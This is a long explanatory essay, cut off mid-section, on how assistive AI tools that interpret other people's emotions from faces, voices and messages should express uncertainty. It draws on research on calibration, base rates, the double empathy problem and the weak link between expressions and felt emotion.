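# How assistive AI should convey uncertainty when interpreting other people's emotions

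## What these tools do, and the terms used to judge them

An autistic employee argues for doing a task differently, and the manager replies, "Fine. Do it your way." The employee can't tell whether this is permission or annoyance, so they paste the message into a chatbot and ask whether the manager is angry.

Software that answers such questions is a form of assistive technology. It interprets another person's emotion for the user from something observable, such as a face, a voice or a piece of writing. Most of its users are autistic, deaf, hard-of-hearing or blind people, who miss part of this information or find it hard to interpret. The *person described* is the one whose emotion the tool interprets, in this case the manager, who doesn't know that a chatbot is involved. An *observer* is any human or model that judges the emotion from outside, and a *cue* is something the observer bases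 that judgment on, such as a lowered brow, a flat tone or a five-word reply.

A chatbot will nearly always give the employee some answer. The hard part is deciding how sure that answer should sound, given that the employee asked because they couldn't judge the message themselves.

### What goes in and what comes out

Some of these tools interpret faces during a live conversation. *Exploratory study examining the at-home feasibility of a wearable tool* (Daniels, Schwartz and colleagues, 2018) describes Superpower Glass, a Stanford University prototype for autistic children. The child wears Google Glass, whose camera films whoever is in front of the child. A linked phone app sorts that person's expression into one of eight categories: happy, sad, angry, scared, surprised, calm, disgust, and contempt, which the app calls "meh". The child receives the result as an emoticon on the display, a spoken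 word, or both. The team trained the software on public databases of labelled facial expressions, then spent about five minutes per family member adapting it to the faces the child would see at home. The tool is meant to teach as much as to help during conversations, and parent and child can replay the video afterwards along a timeline coloured by emotion.

ALEYE, a wristband from the startup HapWare, pairs with Meta's Ray-Ban glasses and turns nonverbal signals into vibration patterns on the wrist. The company opened preorders in January 2026, with first deliveries planned for late that year. It is selling to customers who are blind, low-vision, deafblind or "neurodiverse", a loose term that includes autism and ADHD. HapWare's *ALEYE Preorders are Here* lists what the device recognises, from "sentiments" (happy, sad, confused) to raised eyebrows, eye rolls, waves and crossed arms.

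Blind people can also get a spoken description from a phone. On its *Seeing AI* page, Microsoft says the app gives "approximate age, emotion, and more" for the faces in view. Demonstrating the app for Lighthouse Guild, an organisation serving people with vision loss, James Fala photographs a colleague and hears, "32-year-old man with brown hair and a beard, looking neutral."

Ordinary captions give deaf and hard-of-hearing people a speaker's words but usually leave out the tone of voice. Google's Expressive Captions, a feature of Android phones, captions the audio playing on the device and adds tags such as "joy" or "sadness". *Adaptive Captioning with Emotional Cues* (Ubur and Rho, 2025) describes four prototypes of richer captions for deaf and neurodivergent students of science and engineering, using facial expressions, gestures, highlighted keywords and emoji.

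Other tools interpret text. The Judge, one of a set of small AI tools at goblin.tools, breaks down the tone of a pasted message. TechRadar's *Sick of misreading the tone of messages?* recommends it for the employee's situation, a blunt message from a manager. A general chatbot such as ChatGPT can do the same, and the user can also give it background, ask follow-up questions and have it draft the reply. *I Use ChatGPT to Humanize My Words* (2026), a study of autistic users, calls the chatbot a "bi-directional translator" because it decodes the subtext of what other people write and gives what the user writes a professional tone. The extra background helps, but it all comes from one side of the quarrel with the manager.

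### Felt emotion and perceived emotion

Suppose the manager was relieved to have one fewer decision to make, and typed the reply while walking into a meeting. Relief is the *felt emotion*, what the person described is experiencing. Ten colleagues who saw only the message might agree that it sounds annoyed. Annoyance is the *perceived emotion*, what observers think the person is feeling, and a tool can identify either emotion correctly while getting the other wrong.

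Researchers usually measure felt emotion by asking the person, sometimes straight away and sometimes later. *What You Feel Is Not What They See* (El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost, 2026) uses two collections of recorded speech. In one, speakers rated their feelings straight after each monologue; in the other, they did so later, while watching the recording. They rated *valence*, how pleasant or unpleasant the feeling is, and *activation*, how calm or excited it is. Self-report is the closest thing available to direct evidence of what someone felt, but *I'm Not Mad, Just Focused* (2026), a study of people working alongside robots, warns that people who report a feeling after the event may misremember it or give a neater account of it.

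What a person chooses to express can differ from both what they feel and what a reader perceives. In *Emotion Experience, Expression, and Perception*, Bagdon, Silberer and Klinger (2026) asked people who had written social media posts to label the emotion they felt about an event and the emotion they expressed in the post. Readers then tried to infer the writers' answers. A manager can hide annoyance or sound stern while calm, so the wording of the manager's message shows, at best, what the manager chose to express.

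Most emotion software learns perceived emotion because observers' labels are cheap. Crowdworkers can label posts or clips in bulk, while Bagdon and colleagues point out that labels from the people who created them take more time and money. El-Tawil and colleagues note that large speech collections typically contain only observers' labels. For faces, *Expression of Doubt*, a 2020 Scientific American feature on the dispute over how much a face reveals, describes the usual training data as millions of images and hundreds of hours of video, with each example labeled with an emotion.

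During training the software predicts a label for an example, compares the prediction with the stored label, and adjusts its internal weights to shrink the gap. If the stored label records an observer's opinion, the gap shrinks as the software gets better at predicting observers. At no point does the procedure check anything against the feelings of the person in the recording. In symbols, the software learns

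P(observers call it angry | cue)

and the employee wants

P(the manager is angry | cue).

Hiring more observers gives a better estimate of how people read an expression, but it doesn't show what the person feels. If most observers mistake a habitual frown for anger, the software will learn their mistake, and a test that uses the same kind of labels will count it as correct.

General chatbots learn from huge amounts of text, including people's descriptions of their own feelings, so observers' labels are only part of what shapes them. But when the employee pastes in "Fine. Do it your way.", the chatbot, like a human reader, can judge the manager's feelings only from the message and the employee's account of the background.

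Sometimes perceived emotion is what the user needs. A deaf viewer watching a drama wants to know how a line sounds, not what mood the actor is in. Someone about to send an email may only want to know how it will come across. The problem arises when a user asks about felt emotion and is given perceived emotion without being told.

### Five levels of claim

A tool can say more or less about the same five words. The possible statements fall into five levels, each bolder than the one before:

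1. **The cue.** "The reply is two short sentences, with no greeting and no thanks."
2. **How observers would read it.** "Many people would read this as annoyed."
3. **What the person feels.** "Your manager is annoyed."
4. **Why they feel it.** "Your manager is annoyed because you challenged the plan."
5. **What kind of person they are.** "Your manager is passive-aggressive."

The statement at each level would need different evidence to settle it. The employee can check the first by looking at the screen. Showing the message to a hundred people would settle the second, and the share who chose each emotion would be the *observer distribution* for that message. Only the manager can speak to the third, and might not answer candidly. The fourth depends on events outside the message, such as a budget meeting that may have annoyed the manager. The fifth is about a pattern of behaviour over months,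 which one message can't establish.

A level-four statement also can't be more likely than the level-three statement it builds on, because the manager can't be annoyed because of the challenge without being annoyed. If there is a 60 percent chance that the manager is annoyed, and a 50 percent chance that the challenge explains the annoyance if it is real, then the level-four statement has a 30 percent chance of being true. Yet an answer that gives a reason tends to sound better informed than one that doesn't.

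*Overreach* is a claim at a higher level, or with more confidence, than the evidence supports. A tool can stay at level two and still overreach by being too confident. For example, "Anyone would see that this is furious" is a claim about observers, but it is almost certainly false.

The tools on sale don't keep the levels separate. HapWare lists raised eyebrows, a cue, next to "sad", which a wearer could easily take as a fact about the other person. Seeing AI's "looking neutral" stays at level two because of the word "looking", although Microsoft promises "emotion" in its own summary of the feature. Google described the same caption tags in two posts on the same day in December 2025. Cattiau (2025), in *7 ways we’re making Android more accessible*, writes of "the emotional tone of speech", which is a level-two description, but adds that the tags help the viewer grasp the speaker's intent.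 Ghosh (2025), in *New Android features keep you focused on what matters most*, writes that the tags show when someone "is" joyful or sad, which is level three.

Short outputs make this worse. An emoticon or a single spoken word has no room for "looks" or "sounds", so the wearer of the glasses has to decide whether "angry" means an angry-looking face or an angry person.

### Calibration

goblin.tools deals with uncertainty in one stroke. Users should treat nothing the tools return as "a statement of truth, only guesswork", and should rely on their own knowledge and experience to decide whether a result is valid. This is honest, and more than many products offer. It is also not much use to the employee, whose own experience is what ran out. A warning that applies equally to every answer can't help anyone tell the solid ones from the shaky ones.

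A confidence level can help users if it is calibrated. *Calibration* is the match between stated confidence and how often the statement is right. If a well-calibrated system gives 100 readings with 70 percent confidence, about 70 of them should be right. If only 50 are right, the system is overconfident. If 90 are right, it is underconfident, and its users are ignoring good information. Nobody can judge calibration from a single reading, because a statement made with 70 percent confidence may be reasonable even if it turns out to be wrong.

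The answer also depends on what "right" means, and here the levels of claim come back in. "70 percent likely that people would read this as annoyed" is a prediction about observers, and a panel of readers can check it. "70 percent likely that your manager is annoyed" needs reports from the people who wrote the messages. A system could be well calibrated on the first kind of statement and badly overconfident on the second, and a developer who tested it only against observers' labels would never find out. Nor can a developer simply take the observer distribution and relabel it. If 70 percent of readers pick "annoyed", that is a fact about readers, and the chance that the manager is annoyed might be much higher or much lower. (A user may misunderstand the number in yet another way, and take "70 percent angry" to mean *fairly angry*.)

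Good calibration isn't enough either. Suppose one in ten replies to a challenge like the employee's comes from an angry manager. That figure is the *base rate*, which is how common the emotion is in that situation before considering any cues. A system that ignored every message and always answered "10 percent likely to be angry" would be well calibrated, but it would never separate an angry reply from a calm one. A useful system has to move away from the base rate when the cue justifies it, and only as far as the cue justifies. Some scoring formulas reward both. When the evidence is too weak to favour any emotion, the system can decline to name one, which is called *abstention*.

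### The double empathy problem

Damian Milton, an autistic scholar, disagrees with the picture given so far, in which the employee has a difficulty and the tool makes up for it. Psychologists had commonly explained autistic people's social difficulties as a deficit in "theory of mind", the ability to work out what other people think and intend. *On the Ontological Status of Autism* (Milton, 2012) instead places the difficulty in the interaction between people. Milton calls this the *double empathy problem*, "a disjuncture in reciprocity between two differently disposed social actors". In this account, two people who experience the world differently each fail to grasp what the other means, and the wider the difference, the worse the misunderstanding.

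The problem is double because both people have it, but autistic people experience such breakdowns every day, while non-autistic people rarely do. Milton suggests that many autistic people have, out of necessity, come to understand the majority better than the majority understands them. When non-autistic people use their own "empathy" to interpret an autistic person, the result is "often wildly inaccurate", in Milton's words, and can feel invasive, especially if they ignore the person's protests. Milton (2018) also describes the problem as mutual in *The double empathy problem*, written for readers of the National Autistic Society, a British charity.

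Livingston and colleagues argued in 2024 that the theory and evidence behind the double empathy problem hypothesis are "precarious", that it never properly defines empathy, and that acting on it too soon could harm autistic people. *In Defense of the Double Empathy Problem Hypothesis* (Bollen and van Grunsven, 2025) replies that the older deficit account has the same faults. Researchers on that side haven't agreed on a definition of empathy either, and their tests often treat non-autistic behaviour, such as making eye contact, as the sign of empathy, so an autistic person who feels empathy but shows it differently fails the test. Bollen and van Grunsven also count autistic people's own testimony as evidence, while Livingston and colleagues want quantitative support. The reply shows a double standard, but flaws in the deficit account aren't evidence for the double empathy hypothesis. Still,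 someone building an assistive tool needs only a modest part of Milton's claim, that non-autistic observers can be confidently wrong about autistic people.

Even that much changes what counts as help. On the deficit view, the typical observer's reading is treated as correct, and a tool succeeds when its user reads people the same way. If misreading runs both ways, that reading is unreliable when the person described is autistic, and software trained on observers' labels may present the majority's misreading as fact. Milton goes further, arguing that people construct subtext between them rather than finding it in a message. On that view, the employee may get more from asking "Are you happy for me to go ahead?" than from any interpretation of the five-word message, and a good tool might suggest the question.

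It also matters who uses the tool. When ChatGPT serves as a "bi-directional translator", the autistic user does the work in both directions, using it to decode the manager's messages and to make their own replies sound acceptable to the manager. The manager could use the same chatbot. Suppose the employee answers "OK." and means only that, but the manager finds the reply cold and asks the chatbot whether the employee is sulking. The chatbot is then interpreting the autistic person, who would bear the consequences of a confident wrong answer.

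## What a face can and cannot show

Suppose the manager says "Fine. Do it your way." in person instead of typing it, with a lowered brow and pressed lips, and the employee's glasses display "angry". Unlike the chatbot, the glasses have a face to interpret. Whether "angry" is safe to display depends on how closely facial expressions match feelings, which psychologists have debated for about a century.

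### Three theories of facial expression

Most people believe some version of *basic emotion theory* without knowing its name. Paul Ekman, the psychologist most closely associated with it, held that a few emotions evolved with their own facial expressions. These are usually listed as anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise, and the anger face has furrowed brows, wide eyes and tightened lips. The theory allows that an angry person may leave out one of these movements, or may hide the expression when the setting calls for politeness, following what Ekman called "display rules". Dacher Keltner, Alan Cowen and others have since widened the theory to more than 20 emotions, including awe, pride and embarrassment, with typical patterns that go beyond the face. In either version, the manager's scowl is good evidence of anger unless the manager has a reason to fake it.

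Lisa Feldman Barrett, a psychologist at Northeastern University, defends a *constructionist* view in which anger has no core facial expression. In her view, "anger" names a varied set of episodes in which people scowl, smile, cry or go very still, depending on where they are and what they want. Barrett's *Context Reconsidered* (2022) begins with a close-up of a woman who appears to be screaming in terror. The full photograph shows Serena Williams celebrating a win over her sister Venus at the 2008 US Open. Ekman's side can also explain this by saying that context adjusts the meaning of a face. Barrett makes the stronger claim that the face had no fixed emotional meaning to adjust.

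Alan Fridlund and Carlos Crivelli take a third position, *behavioural ecology*, in which facial movements are tools for influencing other people. A scowl warns someone to back off, whether or not the scowler is angry. Smiles fit this account well. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019), a long review of the evidence, describes Olympic medallists who smiled on the podium while facing the crowd but not while waiting behind it, when they were presumably just as happy. In two studies of judo winners, only 8 of 55 and 25 of 119 produced a Duchenne smile, the kind that raises the cheeks and crinkles the eyes and that many people take as a sign of real happiness. Interacting with an audience predicted these smiles better than the fighters' reported happiness did. If behavioural ecology is right, a label for what the person wants, such as "wants you to stop",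 would be more accurate for the glasses to display than an emotion such as "angry".

*Lisa Feldman Barrett versus Paul Ekman on facial expressions & basic emotions*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that Barrett and Ekman are each right to reject the view they attack, and that they disagree much less than they think. That seems a fair summary for someone building a tool. Keltner himself has written, with a colleague, that facial movements and emotions don't correspond one to one. All sides accept that the link is loose, but the builder still needs to know how loose it is.

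### How often the expected face appears

Barrett and four co-authors address this question for people who use emotion research rather than produce it, including technology companies. They apply two main tests. *Reliability* is how often angry people scowl, or P(scowl | angry). *Specificity* is how rarely people scowl when they are not angry, or 1 − P(scowl | not angry). An expression needs to pass both tests to be a useful sign of an emotion. If everyone scowled all the time, scowling would have perfect reliability but no specificity, and you couldn't use it to tell who was angry.

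Barrett and colleagues examined a meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of earlier research, that covered 76 studies and 4,487 participants. On average, people made the expected facial expression in 22 percent of emotional episodes, with rates for the six emotions ranging from 11 to 35 percent. By a convention that Barrett and colleagues adapted from earlier researchers, a rate of 70 to 90 percent is strong support for the idea that an emotion has its own expression, 40 to 69 percent is moderate, and 20 to 39 percent is weak, so even the highest of the six rates counted as weak support. Most studies didn't report how often the expression appeared without the emotion, so its specificity was mostly unknown.

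Most of those studies took place in laboratories, but a study that filmed families at home over four days had similar results. In situations that the researchers coded as angry, such as sibling fights and arguments over homework, children scowled 16 percent of the time, whined about 21 percent and raised their voices 42 percent.

Nobody can independently confirm that a person was angry, which weakens all these figures. Barrett told Medical Xpress (2018) that hundreds of studies had failed to find a bodily "fingerprint" for any emotion, and that heart rate, breathing and blood pressure vary widely within each emotion. Researchers therefore rely on self-report, or assume that an insult or a film clip produced the intended emotion. Some of the episodes counted as anger were probably something else, which would make faces look less reliable than they are.

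*Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?* (Durán and Fernández-Dols, 2021) is a later, fuller version of the meta-analysis. Its strictest count included only complete expressions coded with the Facial Action Coding System, a standard inventory of visible muscle movements. The average co-occurrence of emotion and expression was .13, or about one episode in eight. It rose to .23 when partial expressions and other coding methods were included. The researchers also pooled studies of whether people who reported a stronger emotion made a stronger version of the predicted face. That correlation averaged .30, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The link was strongest for disgust and weakest for surprise. They concluded that the six emotions do not reliably co-occur with their predicted faces.

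Witkower, Rule and Tracy (2023), in *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals*, drew the opposite conclusion from the same numbers. They estimated that the association is as large as 1.5 times the average effect in social psychology, and larger than 76 percent of the effects reported in earlier meta-analyses in personality and social psychology. They also objected that Durán and Fernández-Dols had excluded studies of amusement from the main analysis of happiness, and had left studies that follow the same person through many moments out of the main analyses. Including these studies, they argued, would make the effects larger still.

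The complaint about following the same person has some merit, and it matters for wearables. Some people have lively faces and others barely move theirs, so comparing people can hide a link between expression and emotion that exists within each person. A tool that sees the same few relatives every day is better placed to detect that link than one that sees strangers.

Both sides can be right about the size of the effect because they are comparing it with different things. If .30 is about one and a half times the average effect, the average is about .20, and a social psychologist has reason to be pleased with .30. With thousands of participants, a researcher can also be confident that the link exists. But .30 is small for judging one person, such as the employee's manager. Squaring the correlation gives the share of variation that the two measures have in common, which is 9 percent, so 91 percent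 of the variation in how strongly people feel is not explained by how strongly their faces show it. If feelings and expressions both follow bell curves, about 60 percent of people whose expressions are stronger than average also feel the emotion more strongly than average, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance.

### What one scowl is worth

Three numbers are enough to work out how far the manager's scowl should move the employee. Say that 30 percent of angry people scowl, that 10 percent of people who aren't angry scowl as well, and that in an ordinary meeting 10 percent of the people present are angry. Out of 1,000 people in such meetings, 100 are angry, and 30 of those scowl. Of the 900 who aren't angry, 90 scowl. That makes 120 scowling people, of whom 30 are angry, so the chance that a scowling person is angry is 25 percent:

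P(angry | scowl) = (0.30 × 0.10) / (0.30 × 0.10 + 0.10 × 0.90) = 0.25

Now suppose the employee has just contradicted the manager in front of a client, and that this alone makes the chance of anger 50 percent. Of 1,000 managers in that position, 500 are angry and 150 of them scowl, while 50 of the 500 who are not angry also scowl. The same scowl now means a 75 percent chance of anger, because 150 of the 200 scowling managers are angry.

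In both cases the scowl triples the odds of anger (30 percent divided by 10 percent). The odds rise from 1:9 to 1:3 in the ordinary meeting, and from 1:1 to 3:1 after the scene with the client. Glasses can't distinguish these meetings from the scowl alone, so if they attach one fixed confidence to it, they will be badly calibrated in at least one meeting, however good the camera is. The employee knows what happened with the client, which is more useful evidence than the scowl.

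The employee learns even less from a face without a scowl. Seventy percent of angry people in this example don't scowl, so the absence of a scowl lowers the chance of anger only from 10 percent to 8 in the ordinary meeting, and from 50 percent to 44 after the scene with the client. A blank display therefore gives the user little reason to feel reassured.

Of these numbers, only the 30 percent has research behind it, and it is on the generous side. Northeastern University's *Do not rely on facial expressions for how people are feeling* gives it as the share of angry episodes in which adults in urban cultures scowl. Barrett told Medical Xpress about 20 percent, and the figure is about 25 percent in the Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in emotion expression research outlined in new report*. All three fall within the range of 11 to 35 percent that Barrett and colleagues found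 across emotions. The two base rates are illustrations, and so is the 10 percent of calm people who scowl. That last number is the one researchers have mostly failed to report, and the answer depends heavily on it:

| Share of people who scowl when not angry | Chance that a scowling person is angry, if 10% of people are | Chance that a scowling person is angry, if 50% of people are |
|---|---|---|
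| 5% | 40% | 86% |
| 10% | 25% | 75% |
| 20% | 14% | 60% |
| 30% | 10% | 50% |

In the bottom row, calm people scowl as often as angry ones, and seeing a scowl changes nothing.

A rare expression can still be good evidence of an emotion. If the complete anger face appeared in 13 percent of angry episodes and only 1 percent of others, seeing it would multiply the odds of anger by 13. The low co-occurrence figures don't rule this out, because they don't measure how often the face appears without anger. They show that a tool detecting anger only from the complete face would miss most anger, but not how far to trust the tool when that face does appear.

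It is easy to confuse the chance that an angry person is scowling with the chance that a scowling person is angry. In the examples above, the first stayed at 30 percent, while the second was 25 percent or 75 percent. Even specialists confuse the two, as in a diagram in the review by Barrett and colleagues that explains *positive predictive value*, the chance that a scowling person is angry, as the chance that an angry person is scowling.

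The arithmetic also assumes that people scowl at the same rates in both meetings. Constructionists and behavioural ecologists would reasonably doubt that, because a manager facing a client has good reason to avoid scowling. A careful developer would want scowling rates for each kind of situation, but few have been published.

### Posed faces and multiple choice

Faces seem easy to read despite this loose link, partly because most of the classic experiments used photographs of people posing. Participants usually see a posed expression, such as a scowl, and pick a word from a short list, such as anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. Barrett cites a large meta-analysis in which Western participants chose the expected answer about 85 percent of the time, and people from cultures less similar to the United States did so 72 percent of the time. These rates are high, but participants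 in such a test cannot answer "confused" or "has a stomach ache". When researchers let people use their own words, agreement drops, and the answers for a scowl include concentration, hunger and wanting to avoid a conversation.

The results measure how well people agree about what an angry face is supposed to look like, which is a rather artificial kind of perceived emotion. Barrett and colleagues found the same gap when people made the faces themselves. Students in countries from Canada and Gabon to Japan and India came moderately or very close to the textbook version when asked to pose the expression they would use for anger, fear or surprise, but people in real emotional episodes mostly didn't.

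Studies of people born blind help to separate spontaneous expressions from posed ones. During real emotions, their faces move much as sighted people's do, in varied ways that seldom match the textbook expressions. But when researchers ask them to pose negative emotions, they produce the textbook expressions less consistently than sighted people do. People seem to learn part of the pose by looking at others.

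Posed photographs are convenient for training software because the person faces the camera in good light and exaggerates the expression, and the label is never in doubt. A classifier trained on them learns the stereotype of each emotion. Even images on the internet are more varied than that. When researchers mined more than 7 million online images, they found 17 distinct facial configurations that went with the word "happiness" and five that went with "anger", and the differences within each set were more than minor.

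### Context and culture

Context can change what observers see in a face, as well as how likely an emotion was to begin with. A wrinkled nose and narrowed eyes look like disgust in a cropped photograph, but may look like anger when the photograph also shows clenched fists. Northeastern University's *You can't determine emotion from someone's facial movements* describes a person with a furrowed brow, squinting eyes and a turned-down mouth who is trying to read a menu without their reading glasses. A camera that captures only the face would miss the menu, which helps explain the expression.

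Basic emotion theory once drew its most famous support from cross-cultural studies. Between 1969 and 1975, Ekman and others tested people in a few small societies in the South Pacific, and the multiple-choice tests produced strong agreement with Western labels for facial expressions. Since 2008, studies of small societies using a wider range of methods have mostly failed to find that agreement. Trobriand Islanders in Papua New Guinea interpret the wide-eyed, gasping "fear" face as a threat. Penn State's *Chapter 9*, a textbook chapter on anger, reports that when Trobrianders chose a photograph to represent anger, 30 percent picked that gasping face, 20 percent a wrinkled nose and another 20 percent a smile.

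The Hadza, hunter-gatherers in Tanzania, did better on a narrower task. After hearing a short story about an emotion, they picked the expected face more often than chance only when the other face differed in valence, such as a smile against a scowl, and not when both faces were unpleasant. Some Hadza participants, and some Himba in Namibia, described the gasping face as "looking" rather than as a feeling.

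These studies tested observers, so they can't show what the people in the photographs felt. When Barrett and colleagues wrote their review, they found no study that had systematically measured people's spontaneous facial movements during emotional events in a remote society. Still, a company selling glasses in several countries should be cautious about assuming that labels from American observers will apply elsewhere. The distinction between pleasant and unpleasant seems safer to use across countries.

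### Software tested against people's own reports

A face classifier adds a source of error because the software has to recognise a scowl before anyone can interpret it. With posed faces, good light and a frontal view, automated systems agreed with expert coders on individual facial movements more than 90 percent of the time, according to Barrett and colleagues. In a 2017 competition using less controlled images, accuracy fell below 83 percent. Newer software may well do better, but detecting facial movements more accurately would not make them more reliable evidence of what a person feels.

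Accuracy also varies by emotion. *Emotional engagement and perceived empathy in live vs. automated psychological interviews* used a commercial classifier called AFFDEX and quotes an earlier test of it on moving facial expressions. AFFDEX correctly identified 91 percent of expressions of happiness, 49 percent of anger, 35 percent of sadness and 1 percent of fear. The test scored only the expression shown, so a smile counted as happy whatever the person felt. An employee worried about an angry manager would be relying on the software for an emotion it identified much less often than happiness.

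*Divergence between facial expressions and self-reported emotions* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2026) compared the output of such software with what 148 Korean adults said they felt. Each sat alone at a laptop and watched 30-second clips from comedy shows, news broadcasts and YouTube, chosen to cause joy, anxiety, sadness or no particular emotion. A webcam recorded their faces, and a commercial package, iMotions, scored the expressions. Participants then looked at screenshots of the clips and rated how strongly they had felt each emotion, from 0 to 9. The clips caused the intended emotions, which participants typically rated at about 7.

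How closely facial expressions matched reported feelings depended on the emotion. For joy, the correlation between people's ratings and the software's score for positive expression was .43. For anxiety, the correlation with negative expression was .28, but in separate analyses of men and women, it was significant only for men. For sadness, the correlation with negative expression was .14, too weak to distinguish from chance. People said they felt very sad during the sad clips, but their typical negative score was 0.18 on the study's logarithmic scale, almost the same as the 0.17 recorded during neutral clips of street scenes, which nobody found upsetting.

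The software may explain some of this, since it agreed with a human rater almost perfectly on joy but only moderately on the other expressions. Choi and colleagues also suspect that the sad clips weren't personal enough to move people's faces. A behavioural ecologist would add that people alone with a laptop have no audience for a sad expression. The result may therefore not apply to a conversation, where the manager does have an audience, though an audience also gives people reasons to fake expressions.

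The study's data cleaning may be more useful to a product team than its correlations. Choi and colleagues removed seven of their original 158 participants because the software had given them implausibly high scores. When they checked such cases by hand, they found that the software had scored eyebrow shape or makeup as sadness, naturally large eyes as fear, and the resting shape of a lip as disgust. Researchers can exclude these people from the analysis, but if the glasses misread a manager's eyebrows, the employee will see the same wrong label at every meeting.

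Software can fail to detect even happiness, the easiest case. *Visual Harmony and Complexity Shape Subjective Judgments More than Detectable Overt Attention* tracked 40 people as they rated the pleasantness of what they were looking at, and the software's "happy" score had no detectable relationship with their ratings. Such mild pleasure may not show on the face. Some researchers who use these programs limit what they claim from the scores. *Emotional contagion in dyadic online video conferences* treats them as a record of outward changes in the face and says it doesn't infer feelings from them.

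Detection errors further lower the chance, calculated earlier, that a person who appears to scowl is angry. Suppose the glasses detect 80 percent of real scowls and also report a scowl on 10 percent of faces that aren't scowling (both numbers are again illustrations). Among 1,000 people in ordinary meetings, the glasses would flag 31 of the 100 who are angry and 153 of the 900 who aren't. The display would read "angry" for each of them, but a flagged person would have only a 17 percent chance of being angry, down from 25 percent for a scowl that the employee saw for certain.

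A builder can recover some accuracy by having the software report broader categories. Choi and colleagues grouped the negative expressions together partly because the software's ratings matched their human rater's better when separating negative from positive than when identifying sadness, fear and disgust individually. The Hadza could make the same distinction between negative and positive. "Looks displeased" would give the employee less information than "angry" does, but the software is more likely to get it right.

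Barrett and colleagues think a system could do better still if it combined many weak signals and learned each person's habits separately. Besides the face, they suggest recording posture, gait, tone of voice, heart activity, gaze, who else is in the room and what has just happened. They also suggest portable brain imaging, which would be impractical in a meeting with one's manager.

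## What a voice or a written message can and cannot show

If the manager says "Fine. Do it your way." over the phone, the employee can't see whether the manager is scowling, and a caption tag such as "angry" has to be based on the sound of the voice. But *The Mirror to Our Soul?* (Juslin, Laukka and Bänziger, 2017) cites findings that people may rely on the voice more than on anything else when they judge emotions in everyday life. A typed message has no voice either, though people sometimes write exactly what they feel, which they can't do with a facial expression.

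### What listeners hear in a voice

In a typical experiment on *prosody* (the melody, rhythm and loudness of speech), an actor says a sentence in an angry or sad voice, and listeners pick the emotion from a short list. *Cross-Cultural Emotion Recognition and In-Group Advantage in Vocal Expression* (Laukka and Elfenbein, 2021) pooled 37 studies of how well people recognise emotions in voices from other cultures. Listeners did better than chance for a wide variety of emotions, both pleasant and unpleasant. They were more accurate with speakers from their own culture, and less accurate the more the two cultures differed. In *Cultural differences in vocal expression analysis*, listeners chose correctly about 60 percent of the time across familiar and unfamiliar languages, compared with 20 percent expected from guessing.

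"Correctly" means that the listener named the emotion the speaker was trying to convey. Posed photographs have the same weakness. *Good vibrations*, a review of research on positive emotions in the voice, reports that 81 percent of the studies it tabulates used actors. According to *The Sound of Emotional Prosody*, which reviews nearly three decades of work, researchers often play the recordings to a few judges and discard the ones that the judges recognise poorly. The remaining recordings are bound to be easy to recognise. As with photographs, choosing from a short list of answers also makes the emotions easier to recognise. *Cultural differences in vocal emotion recognition* describes an experiment in which Himba listeners in Namibia used their own words instead and recognised only amusement more often than chance, although that experiment had confounding factors.

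Juslin and his colleagues wanted to know whether real feelings sound as distinct as acted ones. They played 60 clips of spontaneous speech to 17 listeners, who could choose one of eight emotions or "other emotion" for each clip. On average, 72 percent of listeners gave the most popular answer when the speaker sounded strongly emotional, 58 percent when the emotion was moderate, and 46 percent when it was mild. Juslin and his colleagues conclude that strong spontaneous emotions sound distinct, and that earlier researchers missed this because their recordings were too mild.

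That seems right, but it's a finding about perceived emotion. For many of the clips nobody knew what the speaker felt, so the researchers could measure only whether listeners agreed. They also compare their figures with a chance level of 11 percent, or one answer in nine, which is too low. If 17 people guess at random among nine answers, the most popular answer will get about a quarter of the votes by luck. All three results are above that level too, but the mild clips exceed it by much less than they exceed 11 percent. Most speech at work is mild, and a curt "Fine" from a manager probably belongs with the clips on which listeners agreed least.

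Nobody has found a sound pattern that reliably marks each emotion, and *The Sound of Emotional Prosody* calls the idea that every emotional state has one "illusory". A speaker's sad voice is often lower than their happy voice, but researchers can't say how much lower it has to be before it sounds sad. Van Rijn and Larrouy-Maestri (2023), in *Modelling individual and cross-cultural variation in the mapping of emotions*, analysed more than 3,000 minutes of speech in which people tried to convey particular emotions. Differences between individuals, cultures and sexes explained more of how the emotions sounded than any pattern that all speakers shared. Software is therefore at a disadvantage with strangers' voices, as it is with their faces.

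### Software tested against speakers' own ratings

El-Tawil and colleagues compared the output of software trained on observers' labels with what the speakers themselves reported. The training data was 237 hours of podcast speech from 2,172 speakers, which observers had rated for valence (how pleasant the feeling seemed) and activation (how calm or excited it seemed). One model used the audio, and two others used transcripts. The researchers also gave transcripts to two general language models from 2025, gpt-oss-20B and Qwen3-32B.

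They tested these models on the two collections that include speakers' own ratings. One contains 273 natural monologues of about two minutes each, which the speakers rated straight afterwards. The other contains acted conversations, which the actors rated while watching the recording, in 2,411 segments of about four seconds each.

The measure of agreement is the *concordance correlation coefficient*, or CCC. For predictions x and reports y,

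CCC = 2 × covariance(x, y) / (variance(x) + variance(y) + (mean(x) − mean(y))²)

The CCC equals 1 only when every prediction matches the report exactly, and it is 0 when the two don't vary together at all. It is stricter than an ordinary correlation, which ignores whether predictions are all too high or too low. If three speakers rate their valence at 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 and the software predicts 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, the ordinary correlation is 1, but the CCC is only .37. The stricter measure suits an assistive tool because its user needs to know how the person feels, not just who feels better than whom.

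| Recordings and rating | Software and observers | Software and speakers | Observers and speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural monologues, activation (audio model) | .48 | .03 | −.04 |
| Natural monologues, valence (text model) | .62 | .32 | .30 |
| Acted conversations, activation (audio model) | .61 | .53 | .56 |
| Acted conversations, valence (audio model) | .45 | .42 | .78 |

In the natural monologues, the software predicted fairly well how excited a speaker would sound to observers, but its predictions were almost unrelated to how excited the speaker reported feeling. Human observers did no better at matching the speakers' reports, so a better microphone or a bigger model trained on the same labels wouldn't fix this. Averaging the observers' ratings over a whole monologue lowered their agreement with the speakers to −.18.

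El-Tawil and colleagues suggest that people judge their own activation partly from inner signals that nobody else can observe. It may also matter that some people always sound lively, whatever they feel. Either way, the caption "sounds excited" can describe the voice well, but these recordings provide almost no support for the caption "is excited".

Results were better for valence, which is how pleasant or unpleasant a feeling is. The text models and gpt-oss-20B reached roughly .3 against the speakers' own ratings, about the same as human observers. Scores at that level are useful but far too low to establish how a speaker feels.

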